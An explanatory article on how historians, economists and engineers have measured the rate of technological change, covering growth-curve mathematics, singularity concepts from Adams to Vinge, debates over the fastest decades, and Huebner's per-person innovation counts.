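# Historical measures of the rate of technological change and their use in singularity forecasting

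## What a rate of technological change is and what a singularity would be

Technological change is the arrival and spread of new techniques, machines and materials, and its rate is how much of it happens in a given time. For more than a century, historians, economists and engineers have tried to measure that rate by counting inventions, timing the gaps between turning points, reading patents, and tracking productivity, computing costs, population and world output. They disagree about in which decades technology changed most and whether the pace is still rising. Some have extended their curves into the future to predict the date of a technological singularity, a hypothetical point when technology changes so fast that nobody can use the past to predict life after it.

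In 2026 the idea entered ordinary business talk. Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that the founders of the payments company Stripe had told their investors in an August letter that the world entered the singularity on January 1st. They conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The word "singularity" has at least four meanings, and the word "rate" is also fuzzy.

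### Level, rate and acceleration

Let A be the level of technology, meaning how much a society can do at a given date. The rate of technological change, dA/dt, is how much A changes per year, and acceleration is how fast that rate changes. Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers measure something countable instead, such as listed inventions, transistors on a chip or output per hour of work.

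Researchers can report the rate in several ways, and the same data can show it rising by one measure and falling by another. Suppose an imaginary country has 1,000 known inventions and 10 million people, and adds 50 inventions in a year. Over the next fifty years, the yearly addition climbs steadily to 100, the stock reaches about 4,750 and the population reaches 40 million. The count per year has doubled, but the percentage rate has fallen from 5% to about 2% because the stock grew faster than the additions. The yearly count per million people has halved, from 5 to 2.5.

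"Acceleration" is also ambiguous. A quantity that grows by 5% a year adds more each year than the year before, so it accelerates in absolute terms while its percentage growth rate stays constant. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) points out that exponential growth in machine intelligence becomes a straight line if intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. Technology, like intelligence, has no natural unit, so the shape of a curve depends partly on what its author chose to plot.

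### Four kinds of growth

One equation covers two of the curves that matter most here:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the speed. The exponent r describes how strongly the present level of technology affects its further growth. At r = 0, the level has no effect and technology grows by the same amount each year. When r is between 0 and 1, the yearly additions grow, but the percentage growth rate falls.

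When r = 1, the quantity grows exponentially. Its percentage growth rate is constant, and so is its doubling time. An exponential curve becomes very steep, but its value is finite on every date.

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate rises with the level, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date, called its finite-time singularity. If r = 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the total time in years is 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + ..., which never exceeds 200, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. With a constant doubling time of 100 years, ten doublings take 1,000 years, and the curve never reaches infinity.

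| Year | Level, constant doubling time | Level, halving doubling time | Yearly growth rate in the halving case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 1% |
| 150 | 2.8 | 4 | 2% |
| 175 | 3.4 | 8 | 4% |
| 187.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 8% |
| 193.75 | 3.8 | 32 | 16% |

For the first hundred years the two curves are hard to tell apart, and rough data from that century could fit either. The date of infinity is also very sensitive to r. If the first doubling still takes 100 years, the curve reaches infinity at about year 341 when r is 1.5 and at about year 1,490 when r is 1.1.

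Walsh contrasts the simplest example of a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1, with the exponential 2^t, which has a finite slope everywhere. He says that many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense. On a logarithmic scale, 2^t becomes a straight line, but 1/(1 − t) still goes to infinity at t = 1.

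Double exponential growth lies between these two. Its percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, for example by doubling every fifty years, whatever level the technology has reached. Doubling times shrink here too, but not fast enough for a finite-time singularity. The later doubling times are roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series grows without limit. A forecaster can therefore expect faster-than-exponential growth without expecting a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers this possibility neglected.

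Logistic growth, the S-curve, adds a ceiling C:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/C)

While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has dropped to half of k and the yearly additions are at their largest. After that the additions shrink and the curve levels off. Improvement can also continue forever and stay below a ceiling. A machine that starts at level 1 and improves itself by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, will never get beyond level 2. Walsh uses a case of this kind to argue that endless self-improvement need not lead to runaway growth. The arithmetic is the same as in the 200-year example, except that the gains shrink instead of the intervals of time.

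No real quantity becomes infinite, so when a fitted curve has a finite-time singularity, its equation must fail before that date. The equation can't be used to predict how it will fail. Growth may slow, or the quantity may stop measuring what it used to measure. The best-known case is a 1960 equation for world population that reached infinity in 2026.

### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams tried to put the acceleration of history into a formula decades before anyone spoke of a technological singularity. In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because engines in 1900 got three to four times more power out of each ton than those of 1840 had. As a check, he started with the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer of 1905 and halved it for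 each decade back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, a figure he considered accurate enough for his purposes.

So far this is plain exponential growth. He had no figures for the years before 1800 and said he was guessing. For the eighteenth century, he thought a doubling time of either twenty-five or fifty years would do, because the exact period mattered little once the reader accepted the acceleration.

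In a 1909 essay, printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams calculated an end date. He divided history into phases of thought and supposed that the length of each phase, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would follow for about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and then an Ethereal Phase of about four years, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He added that if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the end would come in about 2025.

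Both dates have passed, but a more serious problem with the rule is that its result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The rule also never leads to an end. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1, not 0, so the phases would shrink to about a year each and continue forever. Adams got his final date because he stopped counting at the Ethereal Phase. He was not dogmatic about the shape of the curve, and in the 1904 chapter he allowed that the human mind, if it behaved like a vegetable, would reach its limits of growth.

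### What writers have meant by a singularity

The word "singularity" came into the discussion of technology through the mathematician John von Neumann. After his death, his friend Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam recorded only that one sentence of the conversation, in a paragraph on von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value science less. He gave no equation or date and did not mention thinking machines. Here "singularity" means runaway acceleration, and of the word's meanings this is the one that a historical series of inventions or output bears on most directly.

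The British statistician I. J. Good suggested in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962) that people might teach a machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and that "an explosive development in science" would follow. In his more famous 1965 version, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

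Good describes a feedback loop but does not specify how large each improvement will be or how long each will take. The explosion could be exponential or hyperbolic, or it could slow as it nears a ceiling, as in Walsh's example. Counting past inventions such as steam engines and antibiotics provides little evidence about which path it would follow, because until recently people did all the designing.

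The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) quoted both men in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself saw the creation of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Vinge also thought that Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge emphasized the limits of prediction, writing that people would have to give up their existing models once "a new reality rules". Beings much cleverer than people would make the decisions, and people could forecast those decisions about as well as animals can forecast human ones.

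He named four routes to such an intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Based largely on the steady improvement in computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described the alternative, in which hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

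In the remaining, mathematical sense, a singularity is a date at which a growth curve goes to infinity. This sense is independent of the others. A population equation can have a finite-time singularity without involving intelligent machines, and a machine more intelligent than any human could make the future unpredictable even if every economic series kept growing exponentially.

Technology leaders who say that the singularity has begun mostly mean something looser. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that it had started that year. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes it as AI speeding up science and technology so much that humans find it hard to keep up. Ordinary exponential growth would eventually meet this definition, because the threshold depends on what people can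 follow. Clark's evidence is a set of AI achievements in mathematics, biology and laboratory robotics, which shows more about what machines can now do than about any long-run rate. Stripe offers different evidence. The company told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year and that incorporations through its service for founding companies had more than doubled. These are large increases, but they count businesses rather than techniques, and a single year's jump fits the early part of every curve described above.

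### Where measurements of pace go wrong

Recency bias is the tendency of lists to include more, and smaller, events from recent times. It can make a constant rate of invention look like an accelerating one. Suppose that people have made ten important inventions every year for centuries, and that whoever compiles the list knows all of this year's, half of those from a century ago and a quarter of those from two centuries ago. The list will contain ten inventions for this year, five for the year a century ago and two or three for the year two centuries ago. These counts follow an exponential curve with a doubling time of 100 years, but only because older inventions have been forgotten. The opposite bias also exists, since an invention may take decades to prove important and a cautious compiler will leave out the newest ones.

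The choice of denominator is harder to settle, because more than one answer can be right. Clark notes that for half a century most countries have seen research productivity fall while the number of researchers grew rapidly. In those conditions, output per researcher can fall steeply while total output holds steady or rises. Total output is the right measure of how fast life is changing, because one person's use of an invention leaves just as much of it for everybody else, so the effect on people's lives depends on how many inventions arrive, not on how many people produced them. Judging whether the pace can last also requires output per researcher, because a total kept up by adding researchers will falter when the supply of new researchers does.

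Early in its growth, an S-curve is easily mistaken for an exponential. If a logistic curve starts at 1% of its ceiling, and an exponential starts at the same value with the same k, the logistic curve will have grown about 9.2-fold by the time the exponential has grown 10-fold. Ordinary noise in historical data would hide that gap. When the exponential has grown 100-fold, the logistic curve has grown about 50-fold, and when the exponential has grown 1,000-fold, the logistic curve has grown only about 91-fold and is nearly flat. Most of the data that would reveal the ceiling therefore arrive after the forecast. But a ceiling on one technology doesn't necessarily limit technology as a whole, since a new technology may take over as the old one levels off. Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 relies on such a succession.

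Researchers measure the rate of technological change in several ways. Historians argue that change was fastest in particular decades, based on the inventions that changed daily life. Other researchers count inventions per year and per person, or measure the time between events in a milestone series, a dated list of the most important turning points. Patents and scientific papers supply much larger samples. Economists use productivity growth, and engineers use the falling cost of computing and the time that new products take to spread. The longest series, which track world population and world output, go back thousands of years.

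## Historians' cases for different decades

Writers who judge technological change by its effect on daily life have put the fastest decades anywhere from the 1880s to the 2020s. They largely agree about which inventions mattered, but disagree about whether to date an invention by its first appearance or by its arrival in ordinary homes, how many parts of life it has to alter, and whose lives to consider.

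### Vaclav Smil and the 1880s

The best-known case for an early peak comes from Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist who writes about energy and technology. In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), he argued that the years from 1867 to 1914 were the greatest turning point in human history since people settled to farm. He sorts the period's inventions into four classes: electric systems, internal combustion engines, new materials and chemicals, and new means of communication. The chemical advances include nitrogen fixation, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser and explosives.

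Smil places the peak of technological change in the 1880s. That decade brought power stations, electric motors, steam turbines, cars, aluminium production and air-filled tyres. Heinrich Hertz also proved that electromagnetic waves exist, which led to radio. Aeroplanes, plastics and assembly lines came after 1900. In *Numbers Don't Lie*, Smil (2020) describes an imaginary American woman who uses several inventions from the 1880s in one morning. She uses an electric iron (patented in 1882), goes to work in a steel-framed skyscraper (1885), takes an electric lift (1889) and makes notes with a ballpoint pen (1888).

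Smil judges an invention by how much else depends on it. He points out that rich countries prospered in the 1960s with electricity but without microchips, whereas no microchip works without electricity. He regards most recent advances as variations on the microprocessor and the use of radio waves. According to a review of his work in American Scientist (2007), he imagines that the eighteenth-century chemist Antoine Lavoisier would have found the world of 1910 full of "inexplicable wonders", but that Thomas Edison, moved from the 1900s to 2005, would have understood most of the machines he saw.

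Judging inventions by how much later technology depends on them always favours older ones, because new inventions build on old ones. Radio could count for the 1860s, since Hertz confirmed waves that James Clerk Maxwell had predicted decades earlier, and the electric generator goes back to Michael Faraday's experiments of 1831. Nothing has had time to depend on an invention made last year, so this criterion will place the peak in the past however fast technology is changing now. It is harder to explain in this way why Smil's four classes of invention, which have little in common, all advanced rapidly within about fifty years. Jonathan Huebner, who counted listed innovations per person, put the peak at 1873, near the start of Smil's period.

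### A singularity that ended in 1918

The statistician Cosma Shalizi went further in a half-joking blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He wrote that the singularity had already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and was over by the end of 1918. He argued that the industrial revolution had every feature people expect of a future singularity. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, people's lives and minds changed in disorienting ways, and distance stopped being much of an obstacle. There were also vast inhuman systems for processing information, which he identified as markets and bureaucracies.

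The economist Brad DeLong took up the idea in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (DeLong, 2013), basing it on what people do all day. He observes that most people in history farmed, herded, spun, wove and dug. In the richest cities few people still do such work, and those who do mostly control machines. Others teach, nurse, entertain and manage. Before 1800, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. DeLong divides the change into two stages. From 1750 to 1870 the industrial revolution opened up the possibilities, and from 1870 to 2010 people set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow.

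This is a singularity in von Neumann's sense but hardly in Vinge's, since Shalizi himself says markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way people are. DeLong also concedes that in 2013 at least a quarter of the world's 7.2 billion people still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had, so for them the transformation was not over in 1918. A transformation that took more than a century can also be the deepest in history without containing the fastest decade.

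### The mid-twentieth century and the great stagnation

In his 2014 essay *The golden quarter*, the science writer Michael Hanlon made the case for the years from 1945 to 1971. He credits them with antibiotics, the contraceptive pill, nuclear power, electronics, mass air travel, high-yield crops and the Moon landing, as well as social changes such as civil rights, feminism and decolonisation. He considers most later progress incremental by comparison. A flight from London to New York took eight hours in both 1971 and 2014, and American death rates from cancer fell by only 5% between 1950 and 2005.

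Gizmodo's *RIP Human Progress (1945-1971)* replied that progress was always incremental, even in those years, and that starting a technology is not the same as finishing it. Hanlon uses a double standard. He credits his golden quarter with the internet because engineers connected the first few computers then, but he counts what the internet became over the next forty years as mere improvement. He doesn't credit penicillin, the jet engine or the atomic bomb to the period when they began, although he says all three were on the drawing board before the Second World War. Gizmodo also doubted that women, gay people and people of colour would recognise the 1960s as a golden age.

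A stronger version of the case counts when technologies reached most people, rather than when they were invented. The economist Larry Summers makes it in *Will our children really not know economic growth?* (Prospect, 2016), a review of Robert Gordon's history of American living standards. During his grandmother's adult life, from about 1920 to the mid-1970s, flush toilets, electric light and central heating spread from a quarter of Americans or fewer to nearly everyone. Infant mortality fell from 75 per 1,000 in 1922 to below 20 in the 1960s. Gordon's explanation, as Summers summarises it, is that some kinds of progress can happen only once. After a country has brought running water indoors and made child deaths rare, it can improve on both but can't repeat the original change. Gordon's productivity figures also peak in the middle of the century.

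Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that progress had slowed since then because America had used up its "low-hanging fruit", such as unused land, mass education and the practical applications of nineteenth-century science. He told The Washington Diplomat that the typical American family's living standards had risen little in forty years because technological progress had slowed.

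Incomes are doubtful evidence for this, since they also depend on who receives the gains. *It's Not the Innovation, It's the Distribution*, a blog post, uses figures from the sociologist Lane Kenworthy. From 1947 to 1973, American output per family grew by 2.6% a year and median family income by 2.7%. From 1973 to 2007, output per family grew by 1.7% a year and median family income by 0.7%. Growth in median income fell by two percentage points, while growth in output per family fell by 0.9. Slower output growth therefore accounts for a little under half of the slowdown in median family income, and distribution for the rest.

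### 1990 to 2015

The economics writer Noah Smith (2023) answered Cowen in *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* by comparing the present with his childhood in 1990. Friends at dinner now look at their phones, and couples mostly meet through apps. Hardly anyone gets lost, because a phone can always show the way home. Anyone who wonders what the Matterhorn looks like can see it in seconds, and what a teenager types online may still be there twenty years later. Smith judges technological change by changes in how people spend their attention and form relationships. For almost all of history, people's relationships depended on who lived or worked near them, and he considers the end of that constraint a more radical change than television.

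He quotes the opposing case from the economist Paul Krugman, who looked at his own kitchen in 2011. Its owners in 1957 had no microwave oven but otherwise lived much as Krugman did. In 1918, a horse-drawn wagon would have brought ice for the icebox, and nearly half of Americans lived on farms, most of which had no electricity. By this comparison, daily life changed far more in the 39 years before 1957 than in the 54 years after it.

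The changes Smith describes are deep but mostly limited to communication and information, while Krugman's extend to food, heat, water and transport. Some of Smith's examples are also less new than they look. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes, who was born in the 1950s, replied that before smartphones people ignored each other by reading books, watching television and listening to the Walkman, and that he never gets lost even without a map app. But books and Walkmans do not put their users in touch with anyone, so his reply does not refute Smith's point about relationships.

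### The 2020s

Cowen now thinks the stagnation has ended. In the Niskanen Center's *Reviving capitalist dynamism, with Tyler Cowen* (2024), he dated it from 1973 to about 2016 or 2017 and cited AI and the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 as his two main reasons for thinking it over. Experts had told him to expect a vaccine in four or five years, or perhaps ten, but the vaccines came sooner. Other technologies have advanced too. In Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* (2019), the journalist Wade Roush listed self-driving cars and gene therapy among the technologies that remained "stubbornly in the prototype phase". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and in 2023 British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease.

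AI is the main argument for this decade, though. By late 2026, a person who can't program can describe software in ordinary language and have an AI system write it. When Smith reposted his essay, he added that AI had radically altered the whole software industry within a few months. AI also weakens the older argument that everything since the 1960s is refinement. In the science fiction writer Terry Bisson's version, the Saturn V rocket was already "in the Wright Flyer", and computers would never tell people anything that people had not told them to tell. The claim about computers is clearly wrong, because AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

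The usual objection is based on economic statistics. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted the economist Torsten Slok's remark that AI was everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Optimists answer with the J-curve, the idea that a general-purpose technology first absorbs heavy investment, which hides its early gains, and raises productivity only later. The statistics would be flat in the early years of a J-curve, but also if the technology never raised productivity, so they can't settle the matter yet.

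Tyler Cowen forecasts that virtually everyone will have a very different job from the one they expected, but that American growth will rise only from 2% to 2.5% a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). He estimates that government, health care, higher education and charities make up 40% to 50% of the economy, and he expects them to adapt slowly.

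People are also poor judges of their own decade. The historian David Edgerton gives the example of an analyst who, in 1948, counted three industrial revolutions so far and announced "an even more staggering fourth", driven by nuclear energy and supersonic flight. Nuclear power became one source of electricity among several, and the last supersonic airliner retired in 2003. The analyst could point to working technologies, as people can now, but misjudged how widely they would spread. In *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) suspects that many standard accounts of which technologies mattered most began as predictions like this one, which later writers repeated as history.

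### Invention, use and whose life

Edgerton's main complaint is that historians date technologies by their invention and ignore when people used them. Steam power, the emblem of the early industrial revolution, was more important in 1900 than in 1800, both absolutely and relative to other sources of power. The world burned more coal in 2000 than in 1950 or 1900. Since the late 1960s, factories have made many more bicycles each year than cars. Smil's example of the ballpoint pen illustrates the same problem. The 1888 design failed commercially, and ballpoints sold in large numbers only after the Second World War.

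Dating by use removes much of the conflict between Smil and Summers, who are largely describing the same technologies. Engineers built the first power stations, cars and electric motors in the 1880s, and most American homes got the benefits between 1920 and 1970. The early date is the better answer to when people were most inventive, and the later one to when life changed fastest. If an invention takes fifty years to reach most homes, a rise or fall in inventiveness today would go unnoticed in daily life for decades.

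Breadth is hard to measure. Gordon recognises three industrial revolutions, and Dourado lists their inventions in *The third Industrial Revolution has only just begun*. The first, from 1750 to 1830, brought steam power and railways. The second, from 1870 to 1900, brought electricity, engines, running water, indoor toilets, chemicals and petroleum, along with new communications and entertainment. The third, from 1960, brought computers, the internet and mobile phones. The second list is plainly the broadest, but its length depends on how one counts the inventions. In his Niskanen Center interview, Cowen wondered whether computers and the internet are one breakthrough or two, and whether AI makes three. Nobody has a rule for this, so a historian who counts computing as one item but electricity, lighting and refrigeration as three has already partly decided which period will look broadest.

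Gordon tried to avoid counting by posing a choice, which Wei describes in *Economic returns from the internet*. People could keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, or they could get everything invented in the following decade but have to carry water in and waste out. Gordon thought nearly everyone would keep the toilet. The technology writer Kevin Kelly replied that farmers in rural China had chosen mobile phones over toilets and running water. Their choice shows less than Kelly suggests, since a phone costs far less than plumbing and a household can buy one without waiting for anyone to lay pipes. But it does show that technologies don't reach everyone in the order they reached Americans.

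The choice of place may matter most. Reviewing Cowen's book on the economics site Econlib (2011), Arnold Kling noted that median income worldwide had done well over recent decades, whatever had happened in the United States. HumanProgress, a website that publishes evidence of rising living standards, accepts that the change between the early nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries has not been matched since, but responds to the pessimists by looking at the whole world. Someone born in a Chinese village in the 1960s may have seen electricity, television, cars and smartphones arrive in one lifetime. If each person counts equally, the decades after 1980 are a serious candidate for the fastest in history, and most of what changed people's lives in those decades was old technology reaching new places.

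### Comparing lifetimes

Many of these writers compare one lifetime with another. Worth printed Cowen's comparison from a 2011 debate. Cowen's grandmother, born in 1905, saw the arrival of electricity, flush toilets, cars, aeroplanes, radio and television in her first fifty years. In his own first 49 years, Cowen had seen the computer and the internet. He added that anyone could walk into a television show from the early 1970s and find its world normal. Summers thought that his grandmother would have been lost in her girlhood home, whereas he would miss little in his own childhood home. In a letter that American Scientist quotes, Henry Adams had already compared himself at two ages, as the "medieval, primitive, crawling infant of 1838" and the "automobiling maniac of 1904".

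A stricter version of the thought experiment has people sleep through equal intervals. Murphy (2015), in *You Call this Progress?*, sends one person from 1885 to 1950 and another from 1950 to 2015, and considers it obvious that the first would be more bewildered. The difference is smaller with other dates. The table assumes that the sleeper lives in a city in a rich country.

| Journey | Would not recognise | Would recognise |
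|---|---|---|
| 1870 to 1940 | Electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, radio, refrigerators | Railways, steamships, telegraphs, factories |
| 1940 to 2010 | Computers, the internet, mobile phones, satellite navigation, nuclear power, antibiotics, the contraceptive pill | Electric light, telephones, cars, airliners, radio, refrigerators |
| 2010 to 2026 | AI systems that converse and write software, mRNA vaccines, driverless taxis | Smartphones, the internet, social media, video calls |

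The traveller from 1870 is the most lost in a kitchen or on a street, but the one from 1940 may be the most lost in a hospital or an office. Murphy's result depends partly on his decision to divide the periods at 1950, which puts television and the atomic bomb in the earlier period. Dividing them at 1940 moves the bomb, and the spread of television into homes, to the later one.

The traveller from 2010 could cook, drive, shop and telephone without help, and little would astonish them except the machines that talk. But that journey covers only sixteen years, so it should be compared with another of the same length. Someone moved from 1924 to 1940 would have recognised nearly everything, because cars, aeroplanes, radio stations and electric refrigerators all existed in 1924. By that standard, the journey from 2010 is unusually strange, though in a narrower part of life than the one from 1870.

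Comparing lifetimes gives weight to what people use and avoids the recency bias of compiled lists. Its weakness is that "recognise" can be interpreted to support almost any conclusion. Murphy says that a sleeper from 1950 would see a mobile phone as a sort of telephone without a cord, but by the same standard a sleeper from 1885 would see a car as a carriage without a horse. Smil's travellers are experts who need to understand how a machine works, while Cowen's grandmother needs only to live with it. These tests can give different results for the same device, since Edison might understand the radio in a smartphone within minutes and still be baffled that strangers use the phone to find someone to marry.

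A sleeper also would not see some of the largest changes. Someone walking through a house in 1970 could not see that a child living there would have died in 1920, or that fertiliser had helped grow the food on the table. Witnesses disagree as well. The economist David Henderson, four years older than Summers, answered on Econlib that his memories of his own childhood home were very different. In a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Phil (2014) drew much the same contrast as Cowen but admitted that he had no answer for someone who values wireless internet as highly as the telephone.

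The comparison is clearest over longer spans. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) points out that for most of history, the technologies people knew as children were still central to their lives in old age. An English farmer moved from 1300 to 1370 would have found far fewer people in the village because of the plague, but they would have been using much the same tools.

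## Counting inventions per year and per person

Researchers try to avoid relying on one person's impressions by counting inventions. They take a long list of inventions, count the entries for each year and divide by the number of people alive. Two such studies reached different results for the twentieth century. Jonathan Huebner, an American physicist, concluded that innovation per person peaked in 1873 and then fell. Five economists who built a much larger list from Wikipedia found that it kept rising until about 1950, then levelled off.

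### Huebner's bell curve

Huebner worked at a US Navy research centre in California and did the study independently. He told Adler, for *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), that promised advances had not been appearing as quickly as people predicted, and that he wondered whether technology had a limit. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) defines the rate of innovation as the number of important technological developments per year divided by world population. Huebner took the developments from *The History of Science and Technology*, a 2004 chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. Of its 8,583 events, he used the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, from 1453 to 2003. He accepted that any such selection is subjective, but thought it useful as long as the compilers applied the same standard to every period.

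His argument depends on the shape of the resulting curve. If technology has no limit, each new technique gives people more to build on, so innovation per person should keep rising exponentially. If there is a limit, innovation per person should rise, peak about halfway to the limit and then fall towards zero, which gives a bell curve. He had an economic limit in mind. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, for example, but it would not be worth the cost.

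The highest decade in his data is the 1840s, which he notes had no major wars. The year 1873 comes from a smooth curve that he fitted to the yearly figures:

rate = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

Here t is the year, P is world population in billions, and the rate is in events per year per billion people. With a constant population this would be an ordinary bell curve centred on 1832. Huebner assumed that a larger population makes the bell taller and narrower, and population growth moves the peak to 1873. The table shows the rate from his equation for several years, using approximate population figures, and the number of events per year, which is the rate multiplied by population.

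| Year | Population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 6 |
| 1800 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 13 |
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.8 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 23 |

If the curve is right, the total number of innovations per year (last column) has also been falling since about 1980, which is a bolder claim than the famous one about 1873. By 2024, the total would have been almost back to its 1873 level, although the world had six times as many people.

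Huebner also divided the number of patents that the US Patent Office issued to American residents each year by the US population. This measure has the advantages of not depending on a compiler's judgement and of leaving out poor countries, whose populations grew rapidly but which, in his view, contributed little to new technology. The rate peaked in 1916 and then declined, apart from an upswing in the 1990s.

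### The forecasts and how they have fared

To estimate how close technology was to its limit, Huebner added up all the events under his curve, past and future, and called the total the economic limit of technology. By this measure, the world had reached 85% of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. He also calculated that in 2024 the rate would fall below three events per year per billion people, the highest rate reached during the Dark Ages. He did not mean the date to be precise, and he told Adler that he was certainly not predicting a return of the Dark Ages.

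Nobody can check the percentages, because the limit depends on how many innovations are still to come, and Huebner took that number from the future part of his fitted curve. A bell curve always falls towards zero after its peak, so fitting one guarantees a forecast of decline. The only alternative he considered was exponential growth. He did not try a curve that levels off or one with several waves, and he published no figures showing how much better the bell curve fits. The past decline appears in the raw data, though, where innovation per person was lower in the 1990s than in the 1840s.

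The forecast for 2024 is easier to test. At three events per billion people, a population of 8.1 billion would produce about 24 events that year. The list ends in 2003, so someone would have to extend it by the same standard to test this. I expect the forecast would fail.

The list has 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and anyone who counts single missions could easily find 24 events of that size in 2024. Huebner, however, argued from the shuttle entries that the list includes many minor recent improvements, so the true decline is steeper than his curve.

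*Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports that patents per person had fallen to half their peak by 1985 but were back to 75% of it by 1999. John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a think tank, added newer figures and put the rate at 95% of the peak. A bell curve fitted in 1985 would have predicted a further fall, but the rate nearly doubled in about twenty years. More patents do not necessarily mean more invention, because patent law and companies' reasons for filing change. Still, Huebner had offered the patents as additional evidence of an approaching limit, and the newer figures no longer look like a bell curve.

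### What to divide by

Suppose that people make 10 important inventions a year in a world of 1 billion, and later make 30 a year in a world of 6 billion. People in the later world see inventions arrive three times as fast, but Huebner's measure, the yearly number of inventions per billion people, halves from 10 to 5. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but wrote that it had become harder for the average person to develop a new technology.

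Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, found the same split in much of the evidence on progress. Many measures per person suggest a slowdown, while many totals are doing well, so whether progress is slowing depends on how much weight each kind of measure deserves. The total is the better guide to how fast life is changing, but Huebner's question about a limit depends on whether each invention takes more people than before.

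But a falling rate per person is weak evidence of a limit, as Huebner's own figures show. He also fitted an exponential curve, which has no ceiling, to the level of technology between 1453 and 1873. That curve doubles about every 100 years. If technology had followed it from 1900 to 2000, the number of innovations per year would have doubled. World population grew 3.77-fold over that century, so the number per person would have fallen by 47%. His bell curve falls by 62% over the same period. Most of the decline would therefore have happened even if technology had no limit and had kept growing at its old pace.

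Huebner expected each person to become more and more inventive if technology had no limit, but that requires technology to grow faster than population. In the twentieth century, population grew too fast for technology to do this at its old pace. His two curves were also still close together when he wrote. In 2004, the unlimited curve stood at about 90% of his supposed limit and the limited one at 85%.

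Huebner considered other denominators and called population the conservative choice. World output per person grew 9.62-fold in the twentieth century, so dividing by it instead would make the decline 2.55 times as large. Dividing by education spending would probably have a similar effect. These comparisons suggest that each innovation now takes more resources, but they don't show that fewer innovations are left to find.

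The world rate of inventions per person also depends on where the population grows. In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) took the result to mean that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking percentage of the world's population. For example, if 500 million people in industrial countries make all 10 of the yearly inventions in a world of 1 billion, the world rate is 10 per billion people. If those countries later have 1 billion people and make 20 inventions a year, while the rest of the world has grown to 5 billion and still makes none, the world rate falls to 3.3 per billion, even though the industrial countries are as inventive per person as before.

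This may not explain the whole decline. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* describes a 2012 study by Woodley, who divided the Bunch and Hellemans events by the population of developed countries only. His series still correlated with Huebner's. Huebner's series also had correlations of 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and 0.853 with an index based on a chronology by Isaac Asimov, where 1 would be a perfect match. But two series can move together over several centuries without falling by the same amount at the end, and Murray's survey stops in 1950. The compilers may also share ideas about what belongs in a history of science.

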